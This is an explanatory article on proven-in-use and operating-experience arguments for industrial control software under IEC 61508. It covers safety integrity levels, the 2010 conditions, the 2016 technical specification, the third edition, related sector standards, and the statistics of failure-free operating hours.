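# Proven-in-use and operating-experience arguments for automated control software under IEC 61508

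## Safety integrity levels and how software is normally justified

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable electronic systems. Functional safety is the part of a plant's or machine's safety that depends on such systems acting correctly when needed. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition in 1998 and the second in 2010. Several industries have their own versions, including IEC 61511 for process plants, ISO 26262 for cars and EN 50128 for railway software.

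Developers normally justify software under IEC 61508 by documenting how they built it. A proven-in-use argument relies instead on a record of how the software has behaved in service. If the record is long enough, free enough of failures, and meets certain conditions, it can substitute for missing design evidence. Engineers and statisticians have disagreed for decades about what such a record shows about software, and much of the disagreement stems from the way the standard assigns reliability figures to software in the first place.

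### A safety function and an ordinary controller

A safety function is an action that brings a plant or machine to a safe state, or keeps it there, in respect of a specific hazardous event. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional safety*, a university text for control engineers, gives the example of a reactor that must shut down when its pressure climbs too high. Three transmitters measure the pressure. If two of them report a value above the limit, a safety controller commands a valve to shut the process down within half a second. The valve also goes to its safe position if the controller loses power. The transmitters, controller and valve together perform one safety function. The software is only ever part of it, because software calculates values and sends them out, and a physical device then has to act on them (Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*).

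The same reactor has another controller, which runs continuously. It reads pressures, temperatures and flows and adjusts the valves to keep the process where the operators want it. In IEC 61508 this is the control system of the "equipment under control"; process engineers call it the basic process control system. The high-pressure trip exists partly because this controller can fail. For example, an output can stick and drive the pressure up, which places a demand on the safety function.

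A plant owner may leave the ordinary controller outside the standard, but then cannot take much credit for it. The process-industry standard (IEC, 2003) does not allow anyone to assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for such a controller, or about one dangerous failure in eleven years of continuous running. The risk reduction claimed for it as a layer of protection must also be less than tenfold. An owner who wants to claim a greater reduction has to design the controller to the standard. The clause makes no exception for a controller that has run well for twenty years, so the owner of one has a reason to look for a way to bring it within the standard on the basis of its operating record.

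Some controllers are within the scope of functional safety from the start. Lundteigen includes control functions that must work continuously to maintain safety, as in railway signalling and much machinery. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, similarly allows that a control system which contributes significantly to safety can be a safety-related system in its own right. Whether a controller is in scope depends on how much the plant relies on it to prevent harm, not on the technology it uses.

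### The four levels

A risk analysis determines how reliable a safety function must be. Analysts estimate how often a hazardous event would occur without the function and how severe it would be, then compare that risk with the level the owner or regulator will tolerate. The function must reduce the risk to the tolerable level. IEC 61508 sorts the required reductions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest.

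Each level has two numerical bands because some safety functions are needed rarely and others often or continuously. The high-pressure trip, for example, may go years without a demand. A function that faces less than one demand a year on average operates in low-demand mode and is measured by its average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when needed. A function that faces more frequent demands, or that runs as part of normal operation, is measured by its rate of dangerous failures per hour.

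| Level | Low-demand mode: probability of failure on demand | High-demand or continuous mode: dangerous failures per hour | The hourly band as years of running per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 |

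Suppose the reactor's trip has a probability of failure on demand of 5 × 10⁻³, which lies in the SIL 2 band, and the pressure runs away once a year. The rate of the hazardous event is the demand rate multiplied by the probability of failure, so the vessel goes unprotected once in 200 years on average, and the trip cuts the risk by a factor of 200.

The two caps on ordinary controllers also follow from the table. A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is the upper limit of SIL 1 in the hourly column, and a tenfold risk reduction is the same limit in the other column, so anyone who claims better is in effect claiming a SIL. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (Ladkin, 2008) reports an observation by the software engineer Martyn Thomas that a function that may fail dangerously once in ten thousand hours, which is above that limit, can be critical and fairly hard to build, yet has no SIL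 and therefore no guidance.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) does not allow claims of a failure probability below 10⁻⁵ per demand or a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single safety-related system, on the ground that these figures are the limit of what relatively complex systems can currently achieve. Many railway signalling functions are SIL 4, the highest level, whereas the process standard describes SIL 4 functions as rare and says designers should avoid them where they reasonably can.

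A SIL applies to a safety function, so suppliers who advertise a "SIL 3 operating system" are using the term loosely. The 2010 edition has a separate grade for components, including software, called systematic capability, which runs from SC 1 to SC 4. It expresses confidence that design faults in the component are rare enough for a function of the matching SIL. Ladkin and Littlewood describe how, in practice, the software involved in a safety function inherits the function's SIL, and how the rest of the software inherits it too if the developers cannot show that the two are separate. All the software beneath a few hundred lines of SIL 3 trip logic may therefore have to meet SIL 3 as well.

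### Why a fixed program fails at unpredictable times

Random hardware failures, such as a corroded valve or a burnt-out transistor, come from physical degradation. Each occurs at an unpredictable time, but engineers can measure the failure rate across a large population of similar parts and use it in calculations. Duplicating a part helps because two valves seldom stick in the same hour unless a common cause affects both.

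Software does not wear out. Its failures are systematic, meaning that each has a fixed cause, such as a mistake in the specification or the code, and recurs whenever its trigger recurs. Duplication does little to prevent such failures, because three controllers running the same program on the same readings will make the same mistake together. Electromechanical relays performed the logic of safety systems until the 1980s, and when programmable controllers arrived, many safety engineers doubted that they should be used for this purpose. According to Lundteigen, one of their objections was that a software fault could stay hidden for a long time until a particular operating condition triggered it. Brazendale (1995) pointed out that nobody can test a computer-based system fully, so a set of inputs that the designer never tried may occur in real use.

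It may then seem odd to speak of the probability that a program fails. Given the same inputs and the same internal state, a deterministic program does the same thing every time. The chance comes from outside. Write *x* for the full combination of readings and internal state that the program meets on a demand, *p*(*x*) for the probability that a demand presents that combination, and *F* for the set of combinations on which the program gives a dangerously wrong answer. Then

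probability of failure on demand = the sum of *p*(*x*) over all *x* in *F*.

The set *F* is a fixed property of the program, while the probabilities *p*(*x*) depend on the plant. These probabilities form the plant's operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input or operating condition occurs in a given use.

Suppose, for example, that the trip program ignores a high pressure whenever one transmitter is running its self-test at the moment when the other two disagree. The program will fail every time an engineer reproduces that combination on a test bench, but nobody knows when the combination will next occur in the plant. If it accompanies one high-pressure event in 2,000, the fault contributes 5 × 10⁻⁴ to the probability of failure on demand, which is in the SIL 3 band. In a second plant, where self-tests run ten times as often, the same code would have a figure of about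 5 × 10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 band. The same reasoning applies to continuous functions, except that the trigger occurs at some rate per hour. A failure rate for software is therefore meaningful and, in principle, measurable, but only for a program together with a pattern of use.

### Grading by method

IEC 61508 lets a developer treat the target figure for a safety function as achieved, without a measurement, once the developer has met all the requirements. The IEC acknowledges that the probability of systematic failure cannot in general be quantified. For software, the requirements cover how people specify, design, code, check and change it, and they become stricter as the SIL rises.

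Much of this consists of tables of techniques. For each SIL, a technique may be mandatory, highly recommended (a developer who omits it must explain why), recommended, left open, or advised against, and some tables also state how effectively the developer must apply it. For instance, documenting each development step is mandatory at every SIL, but the required effectiveness is low for SIL 1 and SIL 2, medium for SIL 3 and high for SIL 4. A strongly typed programming language, in which the compiler can catch many kinds of misuse, is highly recommended at all four levels, while systematic checking of error-prone language constructs is highly recommended only from SIL 3 up. Suppliers turn these requirements into rules for their own products. The safety manual for one of the engineering company ABB's controllers, for example, permits two programming languages up to SIL 3 and a third, which draws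 sequences of steps as a chart, only up to SIL 2. Assessors who had no part in the project then check whether the developers did what was required.

Lundteigen gives the practical case for working this way. An engineer cannot tell from a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour which language to use or how to review a design, and calculated failure probabilities leave out some kinds of failure. A SIL translates the target into a set of tasks. Developers can also produce the evidence before the plant starts up, when there are no operating hours to count.

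The weak point is the link between the development techniques used and the failure rate claimed. Writing about the first edition, Ladkin objected that nobody had shown a connection between a specific technique and a specific quality of software, let alone across a whole range of techniques and all four levels. Even if one were found, he saw no reason for the boundaries between levels to fall at powers of ten. He cited about one error per thousand lines as typical of safety-critical code, and one per 25,000 lines for a company that used mathematical methods throughout. Developers can rarely rule out that a remaining error is dangerous, so even the better figure falls far short of demonstrating a rate of one dangerous failure in ten million hours. Ladkin would have preferred to let developers choose their methods and require them to demonstrate the result, though he conceded that statistical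 testing cannot feasibly do this at the lower failure rates.

Seven years later Ladkin and Littlewood still found it odd that a safety function has a reliability requirement but nobody has to demonstrate the reliability of the software in it. They thought such demonstrations should be routine and knew of very few. Their criticism seems right as far as it goes. Careful development surely produces better software than careless development, but engineers attach the figure in the SIL table to the software by agreement, and no one has observed it. A proven-in-use argument at least starts from observed operation.

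### Three routes for software that already exists

Part 3 of the 2010 edition offers three ways to justify software that existed before the safety project began. Under Route 1S (compliant development), the supplier shows that its engineers followed the standard when they wrote the software. Under Route 2S (proven in use), the applicant demonstrates from operating history, under strict conditions, that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough for the required SIL. Under Route 3S (assessment of non-compliant development), the applicant examines software written in some other way and assembles evidence after the fact that it is good enough. The S stands for systematic. Routes 1H and 2H concern hardware, and although 2H also uses field data, it does not show whether the software is sound.

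Most people who want to use Route 2S have software that works but lack the documentation for it. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical client, who proposes to run SIL 3 software on an existing real-time operating system, one that guarantees responses within set times. The client has logs of some 10⁸ operating hours in which the relevant function never failed. The operating system inherits the SIL 3 requirement from the function it supports, but its developers did not write it with IEC 61508 in mind, and rewriting it would replace it with code that has no operating history. Makers and buyers of smart instruments are in a similar position. A modern pressure transmitter contains a processor and a program, and the same model may have been used for years in ordinary control before anyone considered using it in a safety trip.

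Some controllers are older than IEC 61508. Others came later but from companies that worked to different rules, and Ladkin knew of process-control software in wide use across Europe whose developers had not followed the standard. Owners of such systems already have records of their operating hours. Assessors told Ladkin that a sizeable number of developers simply wanted to put their operating hours into a formula and claim SIL 2, SIL 3 or SIL 4. He and Littlewood replied that this generally will not work, because the software's operation has not met the conditions under which the formula holds.

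## The standards' position: a documented record can replace design evidence

The case for allowing Route 2S is reasonable. Software that has done one narrow job for years in many plants, and has good records, may be safer than new code that nobody has run. The conditions that IEC attaches to the route follow from this reasoning, and applicants who put their operating hours straight into a formula skip them.

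New code has faults even when its developers follow a strict standard. Ladkin (2012), in *Hot Issues in Software Safety Standardisation*, described a large military aircraft whose software suppliers had worked to the two most demanding levels of DO-178B, the civil aviation guidance of the time. After certification, the best modules still had one defect in every 250 lines and the worst had one in every ten, with no significant difference in quality between the two levels. A company that scraps a working controller to write a compliant one may therefore lose behaviour it understands and introduce faults it doesn't know about. The old program has faults too, but engineers have had years to find and remove the ones that its plants trigger often, so those that remain are mostly ones the plants seldom trigger. This reasoning holds only while the use stays the same, which most of the conditions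 on Route 2S are meant to ensure.

Companies also have commercial reasons to use the argument. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), a short guide from a British-based industry group, lists those most likely to find it attractive: plant owners who must supply safety information on components already installed, owners replacing old equipment, and designers who cannot find an assessed device for a new plant. In the mailing-list discussion *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, Ricque (2013), an engineer at Sagem, described European plant owners who did not want to buy expensive certified equipment that performed worse than what they already had. Ricque thought they were right about that. Manufacturers instead wanted to pay less for certification by telling the certification company that a new product contained well-known parts.

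### The conditions in the 2010 edition

Clause 7.4.2.12 of Part 3 applies when an existing software element will carry out all or part of a safety function. An element can be anything from a small routine to a whole operating system. The applicant must follow one of the three routes and supply a safety manual. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)*, a guide for assessors, sets out what belongs in the manual, including the exact configuration of the element, the assumptions behind its safe use and the competence the integrator needs.

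The Association also allows applicants to combine routes. A supplier might rely on the operating record for an old release, use Route 3S for the changes between that release and the current one, and follow Route 1S for everything written afterwards. For software at SIL 3, the guide recommends using arguments from experience wherever possible, in addition to the other evidence.

For Route 2S, clause 7.4.2.12 refers the applicant to clause 7.4.10 of Part 2, which first requires the element to have a "clearly restricted and specified functionality" (quoted by Ladkin). A pressure transmitter that turns a sensor signal into a number meets this condition easily, but a general-purpose operating system offers hundreds of services, and its past users may have exercised only a few of them. The automation company Omron notes, in a summary of the equivalent clauses in the first edition, that the applicant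 may use the element only for the functions and interfaces that meet the requirements.

Documentary evidence must then show that dangerous systematic faults in the element are unlikely enough for the SIL of the safety function. The evidence has to come from experience with a specific configuration, and the applicant must add tests and an analysis of how well the element suits its new job. A service record is therefore never the whole case, even under the 2010 wording. The data must also be good enough to support the claim: Omron lists a sufficient statistical basis for the claimed failure rate and an adequate system for collecting failures. The 61508 Association translates this into a minimum for a plant owner, who needs:

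- a formal system for collecting reliability data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones
- a way to work out from those data how reliable the device is and whether it suits the intended use
- evidence that the old and new applications are clearly comparable
- recorded hours in use and records of every firmware revision
- evidence of the manufacturer's quality and configuration management
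- proof that someone regularly updates and reviews the records.

Few maintenance departments keep all of this for a device they bought for ordinary control, because they had no reason to at the time.

The previous conditions of use must be the same as, or "sufficiently close to", those in the new system. Conditions of use means anything that could trigger a systematic fault, such as the environment, the functions in use, the configuration, the connected equipment, the operating system, the compiler and operator behaviour. If any of these differ, the applicant must carry out an impact analysis, a documented study of what the difference could affect. The study must combine analysis with testing and show that dangerous faults are still unlikely enough for the required SIL.

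How closely assessors examine an element depends on its complexity, its share of the risk reduction, the consequences if it fails and the novelty of its design. These factors come from Omron's summary, and IEC kept them in 2010. A simple level switch on a minor tank needs less evidence than a new type of analyser that protects a reactor.

### How an assessor could pass an unsafe sensor

Much depends on who decides that two uses are close enough, and on what grounds. *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”* (Ladkin, 2013) gives an invented example of how that decision could go wrong. A supplier has installed 100 temperature sensors, all running version 1.4 of the same program. After a year, they have together run for more than half a million hours without a dangerous failure. The supplier wants to sell the sensor to a new customer with a SIL 1 requirement. The maker of some supporting chips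 has replaced them with a newer type, but thorough documentation shows that the new chips execute the same instructions in exactly the same way.

The existing plants normally run at about 100°C. Occasionally something goes wrong and the temperature rises to 500°C for some hours. The operators then shut the plant down, and the sensor's program restarts. The new customer's plant reaches such temperatures for a few hours every day. This is within the sensor's specification, so the assessor accepts the two uses as similar.

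The new chips raise error signals more often in harsh conditions, sometimes four at once. The program logs each signal, but the log only has room for two sets of four simultaneous errors. A third set overflows the log and stops the program. In the old plants, a shutdown had always cleared the log before it overflowed. In the new plant, the sensor fails dangerously about once a fortnight, whereas SIL 1 allows one dangerous failure in about eleven years.

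Ladkin blamed the 2010 conditions for allowing this. That is a little harsh, because the clause calls for an impact analysis of any difference, and both the chips and the temperatures were different. A thorough analysis might have found the log. But the assessor in the story had a plausible reason to stop early, because "sufficiently close" suggests comparing the two plants as an engineer would describe them, and by that description the sensor was operating within its limits in both. The wording did not tell anyone to compare how often the program met a particular sequence of events, which was the comparison that mattered.

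### A software rule in a part that excludes software

The 2010 edition also had a formal defect. Part 3 covers only software, but for Route 2S it uses conditions from Part 2, which covers complete systems including their hardware and excludes software from its scope in its opening clause. IEC acknowledged the problem in 2016. Under the 61508 Association's guide, assessors should treat the evidence as if the software element were a hardware element, which is what the cross-reference implies.

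This untidy drafting matters because conditions of use affect hardware and software differently. For a valve or a circuit board, whether conditions are similar depends largely on temperature, vibration, corrosion and the number of operations. An engineer can measure these, and a small change in them usually changes the failure rate only slightly. A program's behaviour depends on the values of its inputs and their order and timing, and small changes in these can have a large effect or none. A rule for software therefore has to specify these input conditions, which a rule written for equipment in general has no reason to do.

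The German national committee had already been working on a better rule. Its software group met six or seven times a year from about 2009, and the reuse of existing software was one of its two main subjects. Ladkin (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, reported that the committee judged the 2010 criteria inappropriate and that many members of the international maintenance teams were dissatisfied with them. The interested members of the international team met in Frankfurt on 29 April 2013. Audrey Canning, who chaired the team, asked the Germans to draft a replacement, and they finished it on 4 July.

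According to Ladkin (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, the draft, about three pages long, was an attempt to state explicitly the conditions under which anyone can infer the future failures of software from its past ones. The statistician Bev Littlewood had explained these conditions to the drafters over four years. In essence, the new use must have the same statistical properties as the recorded use, and the record must be true. The committee asked experts outside the standards bodies to comment on the text, and hoped that IEC would publish it first as a separate specification and then as part of the next edition, at that time planned for 2016.

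In a talk a year earlier, Ladkin had listed the German committee's conditions and called them a "hugely high hurdle". Very few companies, if any, had such detailed information about how their software had run. Yet each condition had a purpose, because without it, past operation could have been a misleading guide to future operation.

### What the 2016 specification requires

IEC published the result on 13 July 2016 as the ten-page Technical Specification 61508-3-1. It covers software elements that carry out all or part of a safety function at SIL 1 or SIL 2, but not SIL 3 or SIL 4. IEC intended the specification's text to replace the Route 2S wording in a future edition of Part 3.

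A technical specification has less standing than an international standard. IEC's rules reserve it for exceptional circumstances, such as when a committee cannot get enough support for a full standard or when the subject is still developing. The 2010 clause, which does not have the SIL 2 limit, stayed in force alongside the specification. In October 2024, The 61508 Association's guide for assessors still referred to that clause when describing Route 2S.

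The specification begins with a description of the element. It must meet the same requirements as a specification for new safety software and cover the previous use. The applicant therefore needs to know exactly what the software is supposed to do, but not how it was written. The relevant functions are those a requirements document would name, such as "command the valve to close when two of three readings exceed the limit", rather than individual procedures in the code.

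The central requirement is that the applicant must document that the software has run in service with all the combinations of input data, all the sequences of functions and all the timing relations that will occur in the intended use and that the proven-in-use claim covers. A separate clause governs combinations outside the claim.

Ladkin's 2013 paper explains why the record should cover execution sequences as well as input data. A program's response depends on its internal state as well as its inputs, and nobody can log the whole of that state. But a program that starts from a known state and executes a known sequence of functions can reach only certain states, so the sequence can be used in place of the state. The substitute is imperfect because compilers and processors add hidden behaviour, so the same sequence and inputs may sometimes produce different results. If the record contains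 each sequence many times, the hidden variations have probably occurred too. IEC accepts that this does not make the software predictable, and therefore restricts its use in a further clause.

Timing is usually simpler. The most common timing relation gives a minimum and a maximum duration for the operation. The reactor trip described earlier has to act within half a second, so the applicant would have to show that the software had met this limit before, under the same pattern of events.

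The demand for all combinations cannot be met literally. If each of the three pressure transmitters sends the trip program one of 4,096 possible values, there are about 69 billion combinations at any one instant, even without counting sequences. No plant will have gone through them all, because its pressure stays near normal for most of the year.

IEC suggests partitioning the input data mathematically, by dividing the values into classes and treating all values within a class alike. If the program's output depends only on whether each reading is below the limit, above it or invalid, each transmitter has three classes and the three transmitters together have 27 combinations, all of which could plausibly appear in a plant record.

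However, the partition is only as good as the knowledge used to make it. An engineer who sorted readings into three classes could cover all 27 combinations and still miss the self-test fault in the earlier example. Catching it would require including the self-test status, which gives six classes for each transmitter and 216 combinations. IEC defines input data to include internal signals such as diagnostics, so the specification requires all 216. But someone still has to know that the signal exists and justify the claim that the program treats every value in a class alike. The surest way to do that is to read the code or the design documents, and applicants often choose Route 2S because they do not have them.

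Analogue inputs make proven in use harder to demonstrate because a continuous signal has no natural list of values. IEC warns that the demonstration may be difficult for software that receives analogue data or a clock signal. Pressure, temperature, flow and level are analogue quantities, so the warning applies to a large share of the instruments that process plants would like to reuse.

Each combination must also have occurred in the previous use with the same relative frequency as it will in the new one, and the applicant must justify the forecast of the new frequencies. The temperature sensor's case did not meet this condition, because its program had met extreme temperatures before, but rarely. Under the same condition, neither of the two plants with different self-test rates, described earlier, could rely on the other's record.

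The hardware and the pattern of demands must be identical too. IEC gives the processor, memory, clock and data bus behaviour as examples. The German committee's list, as Ladkin summarised it, added the environment, configuration, software interfaces, libraries, operating system and compiler. "Identical" replaces "sufficiently close", so an assessor who follows it has much less room for judgement.

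There must also be adequate evidence that the documentation is complete. The applicant must analyse and test the software together with the hardware on which it will run, setting a goal for each test from the conditions above. The applicant must then estimate the confidence with which each test established its goal and show that this confidence is high enough. The 2010 edition gave no guidance on acceptable levels of confidence, which Ladkin complained about in 2012.

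While the Germans were still writing, Ricque predicted that few would be able to satisfy these requirements. He agreed that the requirements for software had to be very stringent, but expected them to make the proven-in-use argument useless to plant owners and for programmable controllers. He thought manufacturers might be able to apply it to very small pieces of firmware. He also pointed out that most safety systems act only on demand and receive very few demands, because frequent demands would mean the plant was in constant trouble. A trip program may therefore run for ten years and encounter the input combinations that matter only twice.

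The prediction seems sound for complete controllers, but not for a routine that checks whether a message has arrived intact. Such a routine has few kinds of input, keeps little or no state, and may execute thousands of times an hour in every device that contains it. An engineer could meet the 2016 conditions for this kind of element with reasonable effort, and the original argument for reuse also fits it best.

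### What changes in the third edition

IEC has been preparing a third edition of the whole standard to replace the 2010 edition. Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, announced the first full draft in October 2022. IEC put a revised draft of Part 3 to a vote between February and May 2025. It registered the final draft in June 2026, and voting on that draft closed on 13 November 2026. The edition was still in development in mid-November, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

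The new Part 3 includes the requirements of the 2016 specification in its clause on the software lifecycle. This repairs the formal defect, because the conditions for software will be in the part of the standard that deals with software. It also gives those conditions the standing of an international standard. Applicants who have relied on the looser 2010 wording will no longer be able to treat the stricter rules as a separate document.

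The other change goes in the opposite direction, extending the requirements to systematic capability SC 3 and SC 4, the component grades that match SIL 3 and SIL 4. The 2016 specification stopped at SIL 2, and in 2013 Ladkin reported that most people involved thought it implausible for companies to have good enough data even for SIL 2. IEC's summary of the changes does not give the additional requirements for the higher grades or the reason for including those grades. If the additional requirements call for much more analysis of the software alongside the record, the extension may be modest in practice. If they mainly call for more of the same data, few applicants will have it, since the operating hours needed rise steeply with each level.

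The switch from SIL to systematic capability partly reflects the new edition's clearer separation throughout between the grade of a component and the level of a safety function. A supplier with a good record will be able to claim a grade for the component, but the designer of each safety function must still check that the conditions behind the claim apply to that function.

IEC has also revised Annex D of Part 7, which explains the statistics of proven in use, with new wording, explanations and examples. The 2010 version described its contents as "initial guidelines", as Ladkin noted in a 2016 talk. He played a large part in the revision and was fairly happy with it, but he reported that nearly everyone thought the annex was still not enough and that there was a lot of disagreement about what to add. A German committee he set up in 2016 to work on the question broke up. By 2022 Ricque and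 another engineer, Michael Kindermann, were considering a separate IEC project on the statistical evaluation of safety-critical software. The conditions for a claim have become more precise, but specialists have not yet agreed on how to do the calculation that follows.

Part 2 is changing as well, but IEC's list of the significant changes there does not mention proven in use.

### Prior use and other sector rules

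IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, calls its version of the argument "prior use". The different name reflects who makes the case. Under IEC 61508 it is often a manufacturer seeking a product certificate, whereas under IEC 61511 it is the plant owner, who knows how a device has behaved on the site and wants to use it in a safety system there. The owner may delegate the assessment to a supplier or integrator but, as The 61508 Association stresses, remains responsible for the result.

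The process standard distinguishes devices by how much their users can alter them. Its current version, IEC (2017), has one set of prior-use requirements for devices in general and another for devices with a fixed program, such as a smart transmitter whose user can set the measuring range and alarm levels but cannot write new logic. The second edition of 2016 also added a rule that the owner must identify each device by a specific revision number and keep it under a procedure for managing changes. If the device changes, the owner must evaluate the significance of the change and justify continued use of the old evidence. Derbyshire (2016), a safety engineer at DNV GL, quotes the rule in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means* and welcomes it because it lets operators see which devices depend on the data they are collecting.

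This leaves more to judgement than the 2016 specification does. Ricque described three camps in the negotiations. One, mainly European plant owners, wanted the argument to apply to equipment already installed, on the grounds that if it works properly now, it will continue to do so. Another, mainly North American owners, wanted to reuse familiar equipment in new places so that they would have fewer types to maintain. Manufacturers were mostly opposed because they wanted to sell new products and lacked field data, and consultants were opposed because they could not see the justification.

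The European owners had the stronger technical case, because a device that stays where it is keeps its operational profile, which all the stricter rules are meant to ensure. But Ricque suspected that some of them planned to start with installed equipment and later extend the argument to reuse.

In the car industry, clause 14 of ISO 26262-8 allows a proven-in-use argument for a product whose definition and conditions of use are identical to, or have a very high degree of commonality with, those of a product already on the road. This condition is closer to the 2010 wording than to the 2016 specification. Carmakers have an advantage over process plants because a single model may put hundreds of thousands of copies of the same controller into fairly similar use. The applicant must analyse any change to the product or its surroundings since the period of service, and count the field incidents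 that the product caused and that could have violated a vehicle safety requirement.

In railway signalling, operating experience supplements the evidence from design and analysis, which the supplier must still produce. Under EN 50129, the supplier presents a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, which includes the results of a trial under operational conditions. Other precautions protect the trains during the trial.

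Aviation guidance is closer to Route 2S. DO-178C, which succeeded the guidance used for the military aircraft's software, lets an applicant propose service history as an alternative means of meeting some of its objectives, subject to the certification authority's agreement. The authority considers how relevant the earlier operating environment is, how long the service lasted, how stable the software was, how well its users reported problems and what modifications they made. The companion guidance for electronic hardware, DO-254, has a similar provision, which Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* lists among the equivalents of proven in use. An applicant with good service history who lacks one kind of test record can therefore ask for credit on that point without having to present the whole program as proven.

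IEC 60880, which covers software for the most important safety functions in a nuclear plant, also allows operating experience to compensate for some weaknesses in the documentation of existing software, provided that the applicant evaluates the software's suitability and quality. Suppliers have sometimes wanted to rely on operating experience more heavily. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalled working for the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission between 2008 and 2010 on a proposal from an American company and its partner. The companies argued that they should be able to use their software in new power reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure, and the Commission needed to know whether the literature supported accepting or rejecting that claim.

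## How many failure-free hours each level requires

Those reactor suppliers relied on a record of four or five decades without a failure, which is between 350,000 and 440,000 hours for a single installation. An assessor can calculate whether that is enough from the failure rate the applicant wants to claim and the level of confidence required.

### From a clean record to a failure rate

Suppose that a controller fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour, however long it has been running. Engineers dispute whether software behaves like this, but all the figures below assume it. Divide *T* hours of operation into *n* short intervals. The chance of a failure in any one interval is about λ*T*/*n*, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λ*T*/*n*)ⁿ. As the intervals shrink, this approaches

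probability of no failure in *T* hours = exp(−λ*T*).

The assessor knows *T* and wants to find λ, and so has to reason backwards. When λ*T* equals 3, the probability is exp(−3), or about 5%. A controller with a failure rate of 3/*T* or worse would therefore get through *T* hours without a failure no more than one time in twenty. An assessor who sees a clean record of that length can rule out such rates with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence λ*T* has to be 4.6, because exp(−4.6) is about 1%. In general, if α is the risk of error that the assessor will accept, the record must last

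*T* = −ln(α)/λ.

The multipliers are 2.996 for 95% confidence and 4.605 for 99%, which most engineers round to 3 and 4.6. At 95% confidence, 350,000 failure-free hours support a failure rate below 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and 440,000 hours support a rate below 6.8 × 10⁻⁶. Both rates fall in the SIL 1 band. To support a higher SIL, the suppliers would have needed many installations with equally long failure-free records.

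The 95% means that if assessors applied the procedure to many records, the bound they stated would be true at least 95% of the time. Strictly, the calculation does not give the probability that one particular controller meets the bound, although Ladkin and Littlewood explain the figure as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software does, and most people read it that way. To calculate that probability, an assessor must also state how good the controller was likely to be before the record began, as Bayesian methods require.

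For a function that acts on demand, the reasoning is the same with demands in place of hours. If each demand has the same probability *p* of a dangerous failure, independently of the others, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is close to exp(−*np*), so the applicant needs

*n* = −ln(α)/*p*

clean demands. Supporting a probability of 10⁻³ at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 of them.

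This *p* differs slightly from the quantity in the SIL table. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on applying these statistics to software, notes that the standard defines the average probability of failure on demand as an average unavailability, in effect the share of time the function cannot act. A trip program that restarts before the next demand is always available, even if it then gives the wrong answer, so on a literal reading its figure would be zero. The hourly measure avoids this mismatch because it is exactly λ. Annex D of Part 7 nevertheless uses *p* for the demand column.

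### Records that contain failures

A record with a failure in it can still support a claim, but a weaker one. At a constant rate, the number of failures in *T* hours follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ*T*. After one failure, the assessor looks for the rate at which a record with one failure or none would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 + λ*T*)exp(−λ*T*) = 0.05 gives λ*T* = 4.74. For any number of failures *f*, Analog Devices takes a general formula from the car standard, ISO 26262:

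*T* = χ²(*C*, 2*f* + 2) / 2λ.

Here *C* is the confidence level, and χ² is the value below which a chi-squared variable with 2*f* + 2 degrees of freedom falls with probability *C*. Any spreadsheet can calculate this value, which is 5.991 for no failures and 95% confidence. Half of that is about 3, the number in the simple rule. Dividing the multipliers below by λ gives the hours needed.

| Dangerous failures in the record | 70% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
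|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 3.00 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 2.44 | 4.74 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.62 | 6.30 | 8.41 |
| 3 | 4.76 | 7.75 | 10.05 |

At 95% confidence, a single failure raises the hours needed by 58%. With more failures, the upper bound on the failure rate moves closer to the observed average. If 10,000 devices run for a total of 100 million hours and fail ten times, the average is 10⁻⁷ failures per hour and the 95% bound is 1.7 × 10⁻⁷.

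Many people refuse to use the lower rows for software. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, list as one limit of the method that it requires a failure-free record, so an applicant who observes a failure has to start again. The mathematics does not require this, but Annex D of the IEC standard makes the absence of failures a condition of both its formulas. There is good reason for this strictness, because a dangerous software failure reveals a specific fault that will cause the same failure whenever its trigger recurs, and few assessors would let the applicant leave it in place. Correcting the fault produces a different program from the one that ran for the earlier hours.

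### What Annex D prints

IEC kept the annex in the 2010 edition under its 2000 title, "A probabilistic approach to determining software safety integrity for pre-developed software". The annex's main table gives the number of failure-free demands or hours an applicant needs for each level.

| Level | Demands, 95% confidence | Demands, 99% confidence | Hours, 95% confidence | Hours, 99% confidence |
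|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 3 × 10⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁹ |
| SIL 3 | 3 × 10⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁴ | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ |
| SIL 2 | 3 × 10³ | 4.6 × 10³ | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ |
| SIL 1 | 3 × 10² | 4.6 × 10² | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁶ |
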